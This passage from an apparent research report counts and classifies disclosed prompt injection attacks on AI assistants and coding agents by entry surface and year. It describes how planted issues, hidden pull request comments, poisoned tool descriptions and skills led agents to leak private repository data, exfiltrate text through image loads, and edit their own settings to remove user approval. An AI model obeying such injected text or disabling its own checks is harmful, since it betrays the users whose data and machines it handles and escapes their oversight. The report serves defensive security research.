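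A compiler who counted memory as another surface would have to count SpAIware twice or remove it from web pages. Microsoft (2026) notes that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has an entry for memory poisoning. The entry makes sense there because ATLAS lists techniques rather than surfaces. A table with entry surfaces as rows and stores as columns can show both that SpAIware entered through a web page and that it was stored in memory.

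Even a cross-table requires knowing where the injected text came from. Researchers know this when they planted the text themselves, but someone investigating a real incident may find only the sentence saved in memory. Embrace The Red notes that, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log. If the original email or page is also gone, the investigator may be unable to identify the entry surface.

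## Repository content, tool descriptions and skills

Coding agents browse the web too, but much of what they read comes from software projects and add-ons. Strangers can write some of this text without needing permission. The rest reaches the agent only after someone downloads a project or installs an add-on.

### What a coding agent reads

A coding agent asked to fix a reported bug reads the issue, searches the source files and checks the README for how to run the program. It also loads the project's rule file, if there is one, which tells coding agents how to work on that project. The descriptions of its tools are already in its input when it starts. Even a file's name can carry instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in the code editor Windsurf.

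Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, distinguish attackers who can only post content, such as issues and code comments, from those who can also publish tools and skills. The table uses a similar division, based on what the victim has to do first. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, which the maintainers can accept or reject.

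| Text | Who can write it | What the victim has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or comment | Anyone with an account, on a public project | Nothing |
| Pull request | Anyone with an account, on a public project | Nothing |
| Support ticket | Anyone who can contact the company | Nothing |
| Source file or README | The project's maintainers and contributors they accept | Download or open the project |
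| Rule file | The maintainers, or whoever wrote the template they copied | Download the project or copy the file |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the MCP server | Connect the server |
| Skill | The skill's author | Install the skill |

Liu and colleagues put 314 malicious instructions they had written into rule files, then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary coding tasks. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The poisoned file was in the project from the start, so these rates don't account for a real attacker's need to get a developer to adopt the file, a step that isn't required when the attacker opens an issue.

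### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. The server lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests, using the access of the person who connected the server.

The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Playing the attacker, they opened a malicious issue on the public repository. They then acted as the owner and asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. After reading the malicious issue, Claude collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

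Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that this one server supplied everything needed for data theft: private data, a stranger's text and a way to publish the result. The attacker didn't have to find a way to send the data out through a link or an image, as with Bing Chat or EchoLeak, because the agent published it using a normal feature of the product.

Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many people choose "Always Allow". A user who kept the default could have stopped the attack if they had noticed that the agent was accessing private repositories after being asked about public issues.

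The server's code had no bug, so GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked the leak but also rules out legitimate work across several repositories. In August 2025, GitHub added a check for credentials in data passing between the server and public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The check could catch a stolen password but probably not other private information, such as a salary.

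Secondary accounts of this case are unreliable on the details. Maloyan and Namiot get the entry surface right but the carrier and the stolen data wrong. They describe a hidden comment that asked for SSH keys from the user's computer, but Chang and colleagues classify the text as visible, and Invariant Labs' own demonstration took data from private repositories.

### CamoLeak

CamoLeak targeted the Copilot Chat assistant built into GitHub's website through a pull request. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that a researcher found the flaw in June 2025 and rated its severity at 9.6 out of 10. The attacker put instructions in the pull request's description, inside a hidden comment, which is a normal GitHub feature. The project's owner received a notification about the pull request but could not see the instructions.

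The attack worked on anyone who opened the page and asked Copilot about the pull request. Copilot has the same access as the person using it, so it could read private repositories that the attacker couldn't. In one demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unfixed vulnerability from a private project.

GitHub's website loads images only through its own relay, Camo, which rejects addresses that GitHub hasn't signed. The researcher obtained signed addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol. Copilot then spelled out the stolen text as a row of invisible images, and the order in which they loaded revealed the text to the attacker. GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat by 14 August, which stopped the leak. Like earlier fixes for image leaks, this one still let outsiders write pull requests for Copilot to read.

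### Agents that changed their own settings

The GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 let an attacker use planted text to run commands on a developer's computer. Maloyan and Namiot describe how the text made Copilot edit a settings file in the project so that the editor would stop asking the user to approve Copilot's actions. Copilot could then run any command without approval. Microsoft's August 2025 patch required the user to turn on automatic approval personally.

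Liu and colleagues describe the same change to the same file under a different number, CVE-2025-62222. The two numbers may refer to separate flaws, or one may be a mistake, so anyone who matches cases by CVE number alone could count one attack twice. GitHub's own testing found more flaws in Copilot's agent mode, since fixed, that could have leaked access tokens or run code without confirmation. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes injections entering through, for example, an issue or a public pull request that the user asks about.

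CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) affected Cursor. Liu and colleagues list it among flaws that abuse a project's settings files, but also cite it as an example of an attacker taking over the agent through a message in a public Slack channel. These descriptions can both be true, because the injected text entered through the message and the agent then changed the settings file. The entry surface is therefore the Slack message.

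The AgentFlayer attack on Cursor came through a Jira support ticket, so it is classified under business records even though it targeted a coding tool. Someone counting by product would group it with CurXecute and the Copilot flaw.

### Three disclosures about Kiro

Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had the same kind of weakness as Copilot. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, part of the August 2025 series, describes two ways planted text could make Kiro run commands. One changed the list of commands that needed no approval, and the other added a malicious MCP server to Kiro's settings.

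Two more disclosures followed in 2026. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), dated 2 June, credits the security company Cymulate, whose account appears in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026). Planted text made Kiro write a file of automatic tasks without approval, and the attacker's command ran when the user next opened the project. AWS fixed this in version 0.11.

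*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 20 July 2026) describes a separate flaw. Hidden text on a web page made Kiro add a malicious MCP server to its settings, and the attacker's code ran as soon as Kiro reloaded them. AWS fixed this flaw too, but Amazon decided not to issue a CVE, so it is not CVE-2026-10591. The two teams reported their findings within ten days of each other in February, and both attacks abused Kiro's tool for writing files. They are still two entries under the rule of one entry per exploit chain, but a search of CVE records would find only CVE-2026-10591.

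Neither Fishbein's disclosure nor that of Kalendarov and colleagues clearly belongs under repository content. Fishbein's attack entered through a web page. In her demonstration, the user approved the visit and asked Kiro to follow the page's instructions, so it is a borderline case, like the PDF attack on Claude Computer Use. Kalendarov and colleagues say the text could be in a README, a code comment or a documentation page, but they illustrate the Kiro flaw with a web search.

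Their write-up also covers four other products. Three of them (GitHub Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex app) should stay out of the count because they ran a malicious program already in the project folder, with no need for planted text. The fourth, Cursor's command-line tool, belongs under repository content because the researchers demonstrated the attack with a README. Cursor closed the report, and the tool was still vulnerable when the researchers published.

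### Agents that run in GitHub workflows

Projects can also run agents unattended. GitHub Actions runs a project's scripts, known as workflows, in response to events on GitHub, such as a new issue. Some workflows start an agent to sort the issue or review a pull request. An outsider can then both write the text and trigger the agent that reads it.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, text in an issue made the Gemini agent publish its own API key, the credential for Google's model service. Google paid a bounty of $1,337. GitHub had protected its agent with a network firewall,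 a scan for secrets and a filter on the information the agent could see, and Guan got past all of them. The write-up counts as three entries because the attack worked on three products.

Some attacks on workflows can reach people outside the project. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. In the PromptPwnd cases, malicious issues, pull requests or commits reached agents that could run commands or edit repositories. In Clinejection, an attack on a software package's release workflow began with an issue and let the attacker publish an unauthorised version, and anyone who installed it would have been a victim.

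Wang and colleagues also measured how common the weakness is. Their tool traced text from issues, pull requests and comments through 13,392 workflows and flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities. They confirmed 496 as exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. They reported 187 to the affected projects and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24.

Adding 496 rows to a count of disclosures would make every other surface look negligible. A workflow is usually one project's set-up of an agent that someone else built, so the rule in step 3 would count each agent once, no matter how many projects had installed it insecurely.

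A developer normally has to adopt a rule file, but in a workflow an outsider can supply one. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran real workflows in temporary repositories, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In one type of attack, an outsider's pull request added a rule file. The workflow copied the proposed files to the machine where the agent ran, and the agent loaded the new rule file as trusted guidance for reviewing that same pull request, although no maintainer had accepted it.

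At least one serious attack worked against each provider's agent. But the tests covered only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. For Gemini, the researchers also changed the standard set-up so that outsiders' pull requests could reach the project's secrets. The Gemini result therefore doesn't apply to the workflow as Google supplies it.

Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether simulations would have predicted their results. They tried 69 attack routes on GitHub, and 14 worked. AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools, missed 10 of the 14, and two other simulators missed all of them. One successful attack depended on where GitHub's software stored a credential, a detail the simulators left out. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight routes that GitHub's real protections blocked. These errors support the rule that a disclosure must show an effect on a deployed system.

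### Tool descriptions and tool results

An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, each with a description. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that these descriptions are in the system prompt, next to the developer's instructions, before the user has asked for anything. A malicious description can therefore influence the model even if the model never calls that tool, whereas a poisoned result has an effect only after a call. The attacker also differs, because whoever runs the server writes the description, while an honest server can return a stranger's text, as GitHub's did in the Invariant Labs case.

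In 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated attacks through tool descriptions, which it called tool poisoning. In Maloyan and Namiot's example, a tool appeared to fetch user data, but its description contained instructions for the model to read the user's cloud credentials first and pass them to the tool. A user who sees only the tool's name would have no reason to object. Checking the description at installation isn't enough, because the server can change the tool after the user has approved it, which is known as a "rug pull".

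Malicious servers don't always use the tool description to attack shipped products. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-61591, that could let an attacker impersonate an untrusted MCP server during login and inject commands. One of the 36 attacks used a malicious MCP server, and the tally classifies it under tool descriptions. This classification is less certain than most because the server could also have attacked through the results it returned.

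Tool results can also mislead a model about where text came from. Choi and colleagues posted an issue comment formatted so that the model mistook part of it for a separate comment by a maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI then ran the attacker's commands. In another test, a pull request contained a fake tool result, and the agent merged the change without reviewing the code. Defences that held the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to 0.7% or less let through up to 50% of these attacks.

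The comment attack is prompt injection by the usual definition, because the agent followed a stranger's commands. The fake result is harder to classify, because it supplied a false fact and the agent drew its own conclusion. Choi and colleagues count both as indirect prompt injection, and both entered through repository content.

### Skills

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that skills load in two stages. The agent's software first puts each installed skill's name and a short description in the system prompt. The agent reads the full file only if it decides that the skill suits the task.

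Skills consist of instructions, so a defence that looks for instructions where there should be only data is little help here. In one example, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to back up each file to a central server. Whether this is harmless or theft depends on whether the company or an attacker owns the server. Across 202 combinations of a task and an injected instruction, up to 80% of attacks succeeded on leading models.

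PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork is the only skill case among the 36, but Chang and colleagues describe another. The attacker took a genuine skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible characters, so reading the file on screen would not have revealed them. When the user invoked the skill in Claude, the hidden instructions directed Claude to run the attacker's command.

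### Scans of public skill collections

Liu and colleagues note that publishing a skill can require only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. Several teams have searched public collections for malicious skills, and their results differ widely.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers examined every skill their tool flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates skills that hide an attack behind a useful function from openly offensive tools for security testing. *Technical Report* (2026) covers ClawHub, which is a collection of skills for OpenClaw, and the 100 most used skills on the site skills.sh.

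| Study | Skills scanned | Judged malicious | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | Observed behaviour |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | Two people checked all 620 flagged skills |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with a hidden attack | People reviewed a sample of flagged skills |
| *Technical Report* | All of ClawHub and 100 from skills.sh | 76 | People checked some of the flagged skills |

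In the first three studies, confirmed malicious skills make up less than 0.3% of the total. Automated scanners give far higher figures. In *Context Matters* (2026), at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of skills on skills.sh. On one collection, a classifier built on GPT-5.3 labelled 38.8% of skills malicious, and Cisco's scanner labelled 16.7% malicious. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills.

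The automated figures are poor estimates of how many skills are attacks. Even in *MalSkills*, whose tool flagged only 620 skills, 220 of the flags were wrong or unconfirmed. The confirmed figures are better read as minimums, because most teams could not check everything. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which collected 31,132 skills in December 2025, also warns that platforms and users had probably already removed a disproportionate share of the malicious ones.

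Timing also matters because attackers upload skills in batches. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, reports that more than 800 malicious skills once made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, which implies that ClawHub held only about 4,000 skills at the time. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the activity it studied to a single actor. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they reflected a few large campaigns.

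It is unclear how many of these skills used prompt injection. *MalSkillBench* describes most of its sample as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting, while Liu and colleagues cite the Snyk study's finding that 91% of confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with conventional malware. A skill that tells the agent to install malware fits both descriptions, but if the skill instead persuades the developer to run the installer, no model has followed the attacker's instructions.

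### Why the 36-case count has so few of these attacks

Tool descriptions and skills each account for only one of the 36 attacks, though researchers have written a great deal about both. Timing partly explains the low count for skills. Anthropic introduced them in Claude Code about two months before the December 2025 collection, and the list by Brodt and colleagues ends in January 2026, before most of the scans and tests above.

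The unit of counting is a bigger reason that these sources add few entries. Hundreds of attacks in a benchmark count as one entry for each product on which the same chain works. *SKILL-INJECT* used real agents, so its 202 combinations might add three entries, one each for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. The scans add even fewer, because finding a malicious skill in a collection doesn't show that it worked on a named agent.

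Extending the list through 2026 would add skill cases under the existing rules. If each malicious skill had its own row, adding the 703 skills from *MalSkillBench* to the 36 attacks would make skills 704 of 739 rows, or 95%, mostly because a few groups uploaded many copies of similar files. Counting each campaign once would avoid this, but whoever compiles the list would need evidence of which skills came from the same group and what happened when an agent used them.

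## How the mix changed as products gained tools

None of the 36 attacks used a skill, a tool description, a link, a calendar invitation or a business record before April 2025. Most of the indirect attacks from 2023 and 2024 came through web pages or email. The obvious explanation is that products gained many tools over the same years, but the arrival of coding agents and a single month of heavy publication also changed the totals.

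### The 36 attacks by period

Brodt and colleagues divide their list into three periods. The table below applies the checked coding to them.

| Entry surface | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Repository content | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Email | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chat message | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User-supplied image | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Link | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Business record | 0 | 0 | 2 |
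| Calendar invitation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared document | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Skill | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Several surfaces | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Indirect attacks** | **3** | **8** | **21** |
| Direct prompt | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **12** | **21** |

The share of indirect attacks that used web pages fell from 2 of 3 in 2023 to 3 of 8 in 2024 and 2 of 21 in the next period, while the share that used repository content rose from none to 1 of 8 and then 7 of 21. The trend is the same when attacks are coded from the original table's wording, which gives 2, 4 and 2 attacks through web pages and 0, 0 and 5 through repository content. The three attacks in 2023 are too few for a meaningful share, so the comparisons below combine 2023 and 2024, for a total of 11 indirect attacks.

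The number of surfaces grew mainly because the number of attacks did. Six surfaces appear only in the last period, but that period has almost twice as many indirect attacks as the other two combined, and a longer list usually includes more rare surfaces. A random draw of 11 from its 21 indirect attacks would contain about six different surfaces on average. The 11 from 2023 and 2024 contain five, leaving aside the attack for which several were named. The larger number of attacks does not explain why the most common surfaces changed.

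### When products gained each feature

The next table compares each feature's release date with the date of the first disclosure known to have relied on it. The table includes memory, although it is a data store, because it let an attack's effects outlast the conversation. Rehberger's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* described his first attack on ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, four months before SpAIware.

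| Feature | Released in | What it opened | First disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | Bing Chat, February 2023 | Web page | Bing Chat, February 2023 | Under a month |
| Searching mail | Microsoft 365 Copilot, November 2023 | Email | Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024 | 9 months |
| Saved memory | ChatGPT, February 2024 (test users) | A store | False memories in ChatGPT, May 2024 | 3 months |
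| Operating a computer | Claude Computer Use, October 2024 | Code execution from a web page | Claude Computer Use, October 2024 | Under a month |
| MCP | November 2024 | Tool description | Malicious MCP servers, April 2025 | 5 months |
| Running commands in a code editor | GitHub Copilot's agent mode, February 2025 (preview) | Code execution from repository content | GitHub Copilot, August 2025 | 6 months |
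| Skills | Claude Code, October 2025 | Skill | Claude Cowork, January 2026 | 3 months |
| Built-in agents for GitHub workflows | GitHub Agentic Workflows, February 2026 | Issues read by an unattended agent | GitLost, July 2026 | 5 months |

The gaps are longer than the time researchers needed, because researchers often wait for a vendor's fix before publishing. Rehberger had shown Microsoft his full attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by February 2024, three months after the product's release.

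The order of the dates is weak evidence, since nobody can attack a feature before it exists. Attacks that researchers thought of before they could try them on a real product are stronger evidence. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues could try their email attack only on a mock application. A qualifying email attack followed once Rehberger could test Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Repository content was already an available surface in 2023, when GitHub Copilot could read code comments, but new tools made it more valuable to attackers. Planted comments had only a weak effect while Copilot could suggest code but not run it. By August 2025 it could run commands, so an attacker could use text in a source file to take control of a developer's computer.

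MCP created a new surface, the tool description. In April 2025, five months after the protocol's release, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* described attacks through it.

Vendors expected some of these attacks. In June 2025, OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, internet access that was off by default. Willison notes that the documentation included an example attack in which an issue asks the agent to run a script that sends the latest code change to an outside site.

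### New products and changes within existing ones

A surface's share can rise because researchers start testing a new kind of product that reads it, or because attacks on existing products change. The following formula separates the two:

S = w × c + (1 − w) × o

Here S is the surface's share of all indirect attacks, and w is the share of attacks that targeted coding tools. Among attacks on coding tools, c is the surface's share, and o is its share among attacks on all other products.

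Ten of the 21 latest attacks targeted coding tools, compared with none of the 11 earlier attacks. Brodt and colleagues label seven of the ten as attacks on coding assistants and list the other three, both Devin attacks and AgentHopper, under AI agents and AI worms.

| Products | Period | Attacks | Web page | Repository content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other products | 2023–2024 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Other products | 2025 to January 2026 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
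| Coding tools | 2025 to January 2026 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose coding tools had joined the list while attacks on other products kept their earlier mix. The shares would then have been:

- **Repository content:** 10/21 × 6/10 + 11/21 × 1/11 = 7/21, or 33%
- **Web pages:** 10/21 × 1/10 + 11/21 × 5/11 = 6/21, or 29%

If researchers had never tested coding tools, but the mix among other products had changed as it did, both surfaces would have accounted for 1 attack in 11, or 9%.

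| Share of indirect attacks | 2023–2024 | Only coding tools added | Only other products' mix changed | Actual, 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository content | 9% | 33% | 9% | 33% |
| Web page | 45% | 29% | 9% | 10% |

Coding tools account for the whole rise in repository content's share of exploits. Among exploits of other products, that share was 1 in 11 in both periods. Web pages' share would have fallen even without coding tools, because attacks on other products moved to other surfaces. Adding coding tools alone would have produced a little under half of that fall.

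The result for repository content depends partly on which products count as coding tools. If that category includes only the seven attacks that Brodt and colleagues put in it, new products account for 16 of the 24 percentage points, and the rest comes from a change among "other products", which then include Devin. Counting Devin as a coding tool makes more sense, since its main purpose is writing software.

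Among "other products", the fall in attacks through web pages alone came from general assistants, AI browsers and computer-use agents. Workplace assistants had no such attacks in either period. Web pages accounted for 5 of the 8 attacks on the first three types in 2023 and 2024, and 1 of 7 later. The other six later attacks used links, a calendar invitation, a GitHub issue, a skill and, in one case, both email and a shared file.

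This can happen within a single product, such as ChatGPT. SpAIware reached ChatGPT through a web page in 2024, and ZombieAgent reached it through email and a shared file in January 2026, after ChatGPT had gained connections to users' accounts. Some of the change within "other products" also comes from new products, such as browsers with built-in or added agents. Brodt and colleagues list no attack on such a browser before August 2025. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests run on seven of them in January and February 2026.

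Researchers had many new coding tools to test. Help Net Security's report on OWASP's survey lists five coding agents as the fastest-growing agent projects: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cline and Aider.

### How much August 2025 changed the totals

Rehberger's daily series ran through August 2025, the month of the large security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON. The 36 attacks include five from his series, counting AgentHopper under its corrected date, and four others from the same month. If publication habits produced the shift, it should disappear when these nine attacks are excluded.

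| Attacks from 2025 to January 2026 | Total | Web page | Repository content |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 2 (10%) | 7 (33%) |
| Without the five from Rehberger's series | 16 | 1 (6%) | 3 (19%) |
| Without any from August 2025 | 12 | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) |

The fall in the use of web pages passes both tests, but the rise in the use of repository content fails the stricter one because six of the seven attacks that used it date from August 2025. This list alone can't show whether the rise reflects a lasting change or one busy month.

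The set of 36 attacks leaves out many others from the same period, so the test needs a wider set. Ten more disclosures from February 2025 to January 2026 fit the inclusion rules, and none of them are from August 2025.

| Entry surface | Disclosures missing from the 36 |
|---|---|
| Web page | Comet's screenshots, Fellou, Antigravity |
| Repository content | GitHub MCP, GitLab Duo, OpenAI's Operator |
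| Email | ShadowLeak, Superhuman |
| Business record | Atlassian's MCP server |
| Link | CometJacking |

Willison describes eight of these, including text in a public project's source code that made GitLab's Duo chatbot leak a private code change, and a support ticket that reached an agent through Atlassian's server. The Record covers ShadowLeak, a September 2025 email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. *open sesame* dates CometJacking, a link attack on Perplexity's browser, to October 2025, a month before HashJack.

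With these ten added, repository content accounts for 10 of 31 attacks (32%) and web pages for 5 of 31 (16%). Without August 2025, each accounts for 4 of 22 (18%). For repository content, that is twice the earlier share of 9%, but the earlier share is based on a single attack. The 2023 and 2024 data are probably missing cases too, and adding them could raise or lower the shares for those years. Including August 2025 clearly exaggerates the rise in repository content's share, but may not account for all of it.

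### Disclosures from February to November 2026

A separate list for 2026 provides another check because no daily series dominates it. It draws on The Hacker News articles tagged "Prompt Injection", Willison's posts on data theft, searches for attacks on named products, and the dated product attacks in the sections above. The search covered the tagged articles from 7 July to 23 September but only individual articles from other months, so the list undercounts those months. It includes academic papers only if The Hacker News reported them. Many entries rely on news accounts, so their surfaces are less certain than those of the ten rows checked earlier.

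Most of the new web page cases involve consumer assistants. The Hacker News reports that a malicious page could extract private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal agent, without an approval prompt. Adversa AI says its attack page made xAI's chatbot Grok send out the user's name and current prompts in 8 of 20 attempts. The Hacker News also describes ChatGPhish, an attack in which a page that ChatGPT had summarised could place phishing links in the answer. Willison describes a website that led Claude through a series of links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

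Files also became more prominent. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a document that gave an attacker a live channel for sending prompts into the user's Copilot session. The Hacker News reports that hidden instructions in a Word document made Copilot alter figures in a report and copy the instructions into the new file. The attack in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) began with a single link.

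This report codes the surface as "unspecified" for several attacks whose reports are hard to code. One is PleaseFix, which the security company Zenity used to take over five AI browsers through an email, a calendar invitation or a web page, according to Notebookcheck. Zenity had first shown it on Comet in March, and CyberScoop describes a separate flaw from that work, also coded "unspecified", that exposed the user's password manager. Two more are an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and Check Point's attack on ChatGPT, which is described in eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

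eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers three coding agents running in their vendors' own GitHub repositories. It specifies an issue as the entry point for Claude Code, and all three count here under repository content.

The last column of the table applies the rule of one entry per exploit chain and product.

| Attack | Month in 2026 | Product | Entry surface | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
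| PleaseFix, first version | March | Comet | Unspecified | 2 |
| Comment and Control | April | Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action, GitHub Copilot agent | Repository content | 3 |
| PipeLeak | April | Agentforce | Business record | 1 |
| ShareLeak | April | Copilot Studio agent | Business record | 1 |
| Copirate 365 | After March | Microsoft 365 Copilot (two chains), consumer Copilot | Document | 3 |
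| Copilot Cowork file theft | May | Copilot Cowork | Unspecified | 1 |
| ChatGPhish | May | ChatGPT | Web page | 1 |
| Notification attack | About June | Gemini on Android | Chat message | 1 |
| SearchLeak | June | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | 1 |
| Automatic-task attack | June | Kiro | Web page | 1 |
| README attack | June | Cursor's command-line tool | Repository content | 1 |
| GitLost | July | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Repository content | 1 |
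| MemGhost | July | OpenClaw, NanoClaw, Hermes, Claude Code SDK | Email | 4 |
| Agent data injection | July | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Repository content | 3 |
| Linked-page attack | July | Claude | Web page | 1 |
| Settings attack | July | Kiro | Web page | 1 |
| Hidden pull request comment | July | Azure DevOps MCP server | Repository content | 1 |
| Agent Builder attack | July | ChatGPT Workspace Agent Builder | Link | 1 |
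| Self-copying document | July | Copilot for Word | Document | 1 |
| File attack | August | Rovo | Document | 1 |
| RovoBlast | August | Rovo | Link | 1 |
| ChatMate | August | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document | 1 |
| PleaseFix, extended | August | Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Atlas, Copilot in Edge | Unspecified | 4 |
| GitHub workflow attacks | August | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex | Repository content | 3 |
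| CoSnitch link | August | Consumer Copilot | Link | 1 |
| CoSnitch memory attack | August | Consumer Copilot | Web page | 1 |
| Cryptographic Context Injection | August | Grok | Web page | 1 |
| Session hijack | September | ChatGPT | Unspecified | 1 |
| Muse attack | November | Meta Muse | Web page | 1 |

The June date for the automatic-task and README attacks comes from AWS's bulletin on Kiro. The Hacker News reports that AWS considers Kiro's July flaw covered by CVE-2026-10591, the CVE for the June flaw. This conflicts with the earlier account that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE. The two attacks remain separate entries either way.

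| Entry surface | Each line counted once | Each chain and product counted |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 7 | 7 |
| Repository content | 6 | 12 |
| Document | 4 | 6 |
| Link | 4 | 4 |
| Business record | 2 | 2 |
| Email | 1 | 4 |
| Chat message | 1 | 1 |
| Unspecified | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **44** |

Web pages lead narrowly if each line is counted once, which is closer to how Brodt and colleagues built their list. They give HashJack one row, although it worked on three products. Repository content leads if each affected product is counted separately, because researchers can often try the same issue or comment on several coding agents.

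The list supports the earlier finding about coding tools. Repository content was used in 6 of the 8 entries involving coding agents, compared with 6 of 10 in the previous period, and in none of the other 21 entries. None of the six is Rehberger's. Disclosures from August 2025 may have inflated the earlier figure, but such attacks on coding agents continued the following year.

Several choices affect these totals. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tests malicious tool descriptions, and Promptfoo lists seven affected products. If the attack worked on all seven, this paper alone would make the count for tool descriptions equal to that for web pages in the right-hand column. The table also omits skills, for which SKILL-INJECT could add about three entries.

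Aviatrix summarises an August talk on web page attacks against Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser. The list omits the talk because the summary doesn't document a specific exploit chain and conference talks often repeat earlier findings. The list also omits an August case involving Claude Code, because Willison accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website.

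The end date also affects the counts. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three email attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Extending the list by three days would add them, raising email from four entries to seven.

### Whether web attacks became fewer

The share of attacks that used web pages fell, but their number shows no sign of falling. Of the 36 attacks, two from 2023, three from 2024 and two from 2025 to January 2026 used web pages. Adding the attacks on Comet, Fellou and Antigravity, which are missing from the 36, raises the last count to five. The 2026 list has seven web page attacks in ten months. These counts come from different searches, so they don't establish an increase either.

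Web pages' share did not keep falling in 2026. They account for 24% of the lines in the new list, or 16% if each chain and product is counted separately, compared with 10% of the attacks in the last period of the 36-attack list. Among products other than coding tools, web pages accounted for 5 of 11 attacks, then 1 of 11, and then 5 of 21 lines. The 1 of 11 is partly due to which attacks Brodt and colleagues selected, since all three of the missing web attacks belong to that period.

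## Comparing the count with injections found in live content

A list of disclosures records attacks that researchers tried and chose to publish. In 2026, several teams published results from searching live web pages, GitHub and résumés for planted instructions, regardless of who wrote them. Much of the text they found was a joke, a notice to web crawlers or a software project's message to its own agents. Not all planted instructions are therefore attempted attacks, and those that are may never have worked on anyone.

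### The public web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (single site names, such as www.example.org) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search produced 27,860 matches, but many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Reviewers confirmed 12,075 of the matches as instructions meant for an AI system, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

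The paper's headline figure of 15,387 instances also includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers retrieved only results that matched a phrase from these engines, so there is no total to divide these instances by. Dividing the headline figure by the 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses gives about 13 per million, which is the web rate that Nakibly and Babo quote in their GitHub census. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 instances and 8 affected pages per million addresses.

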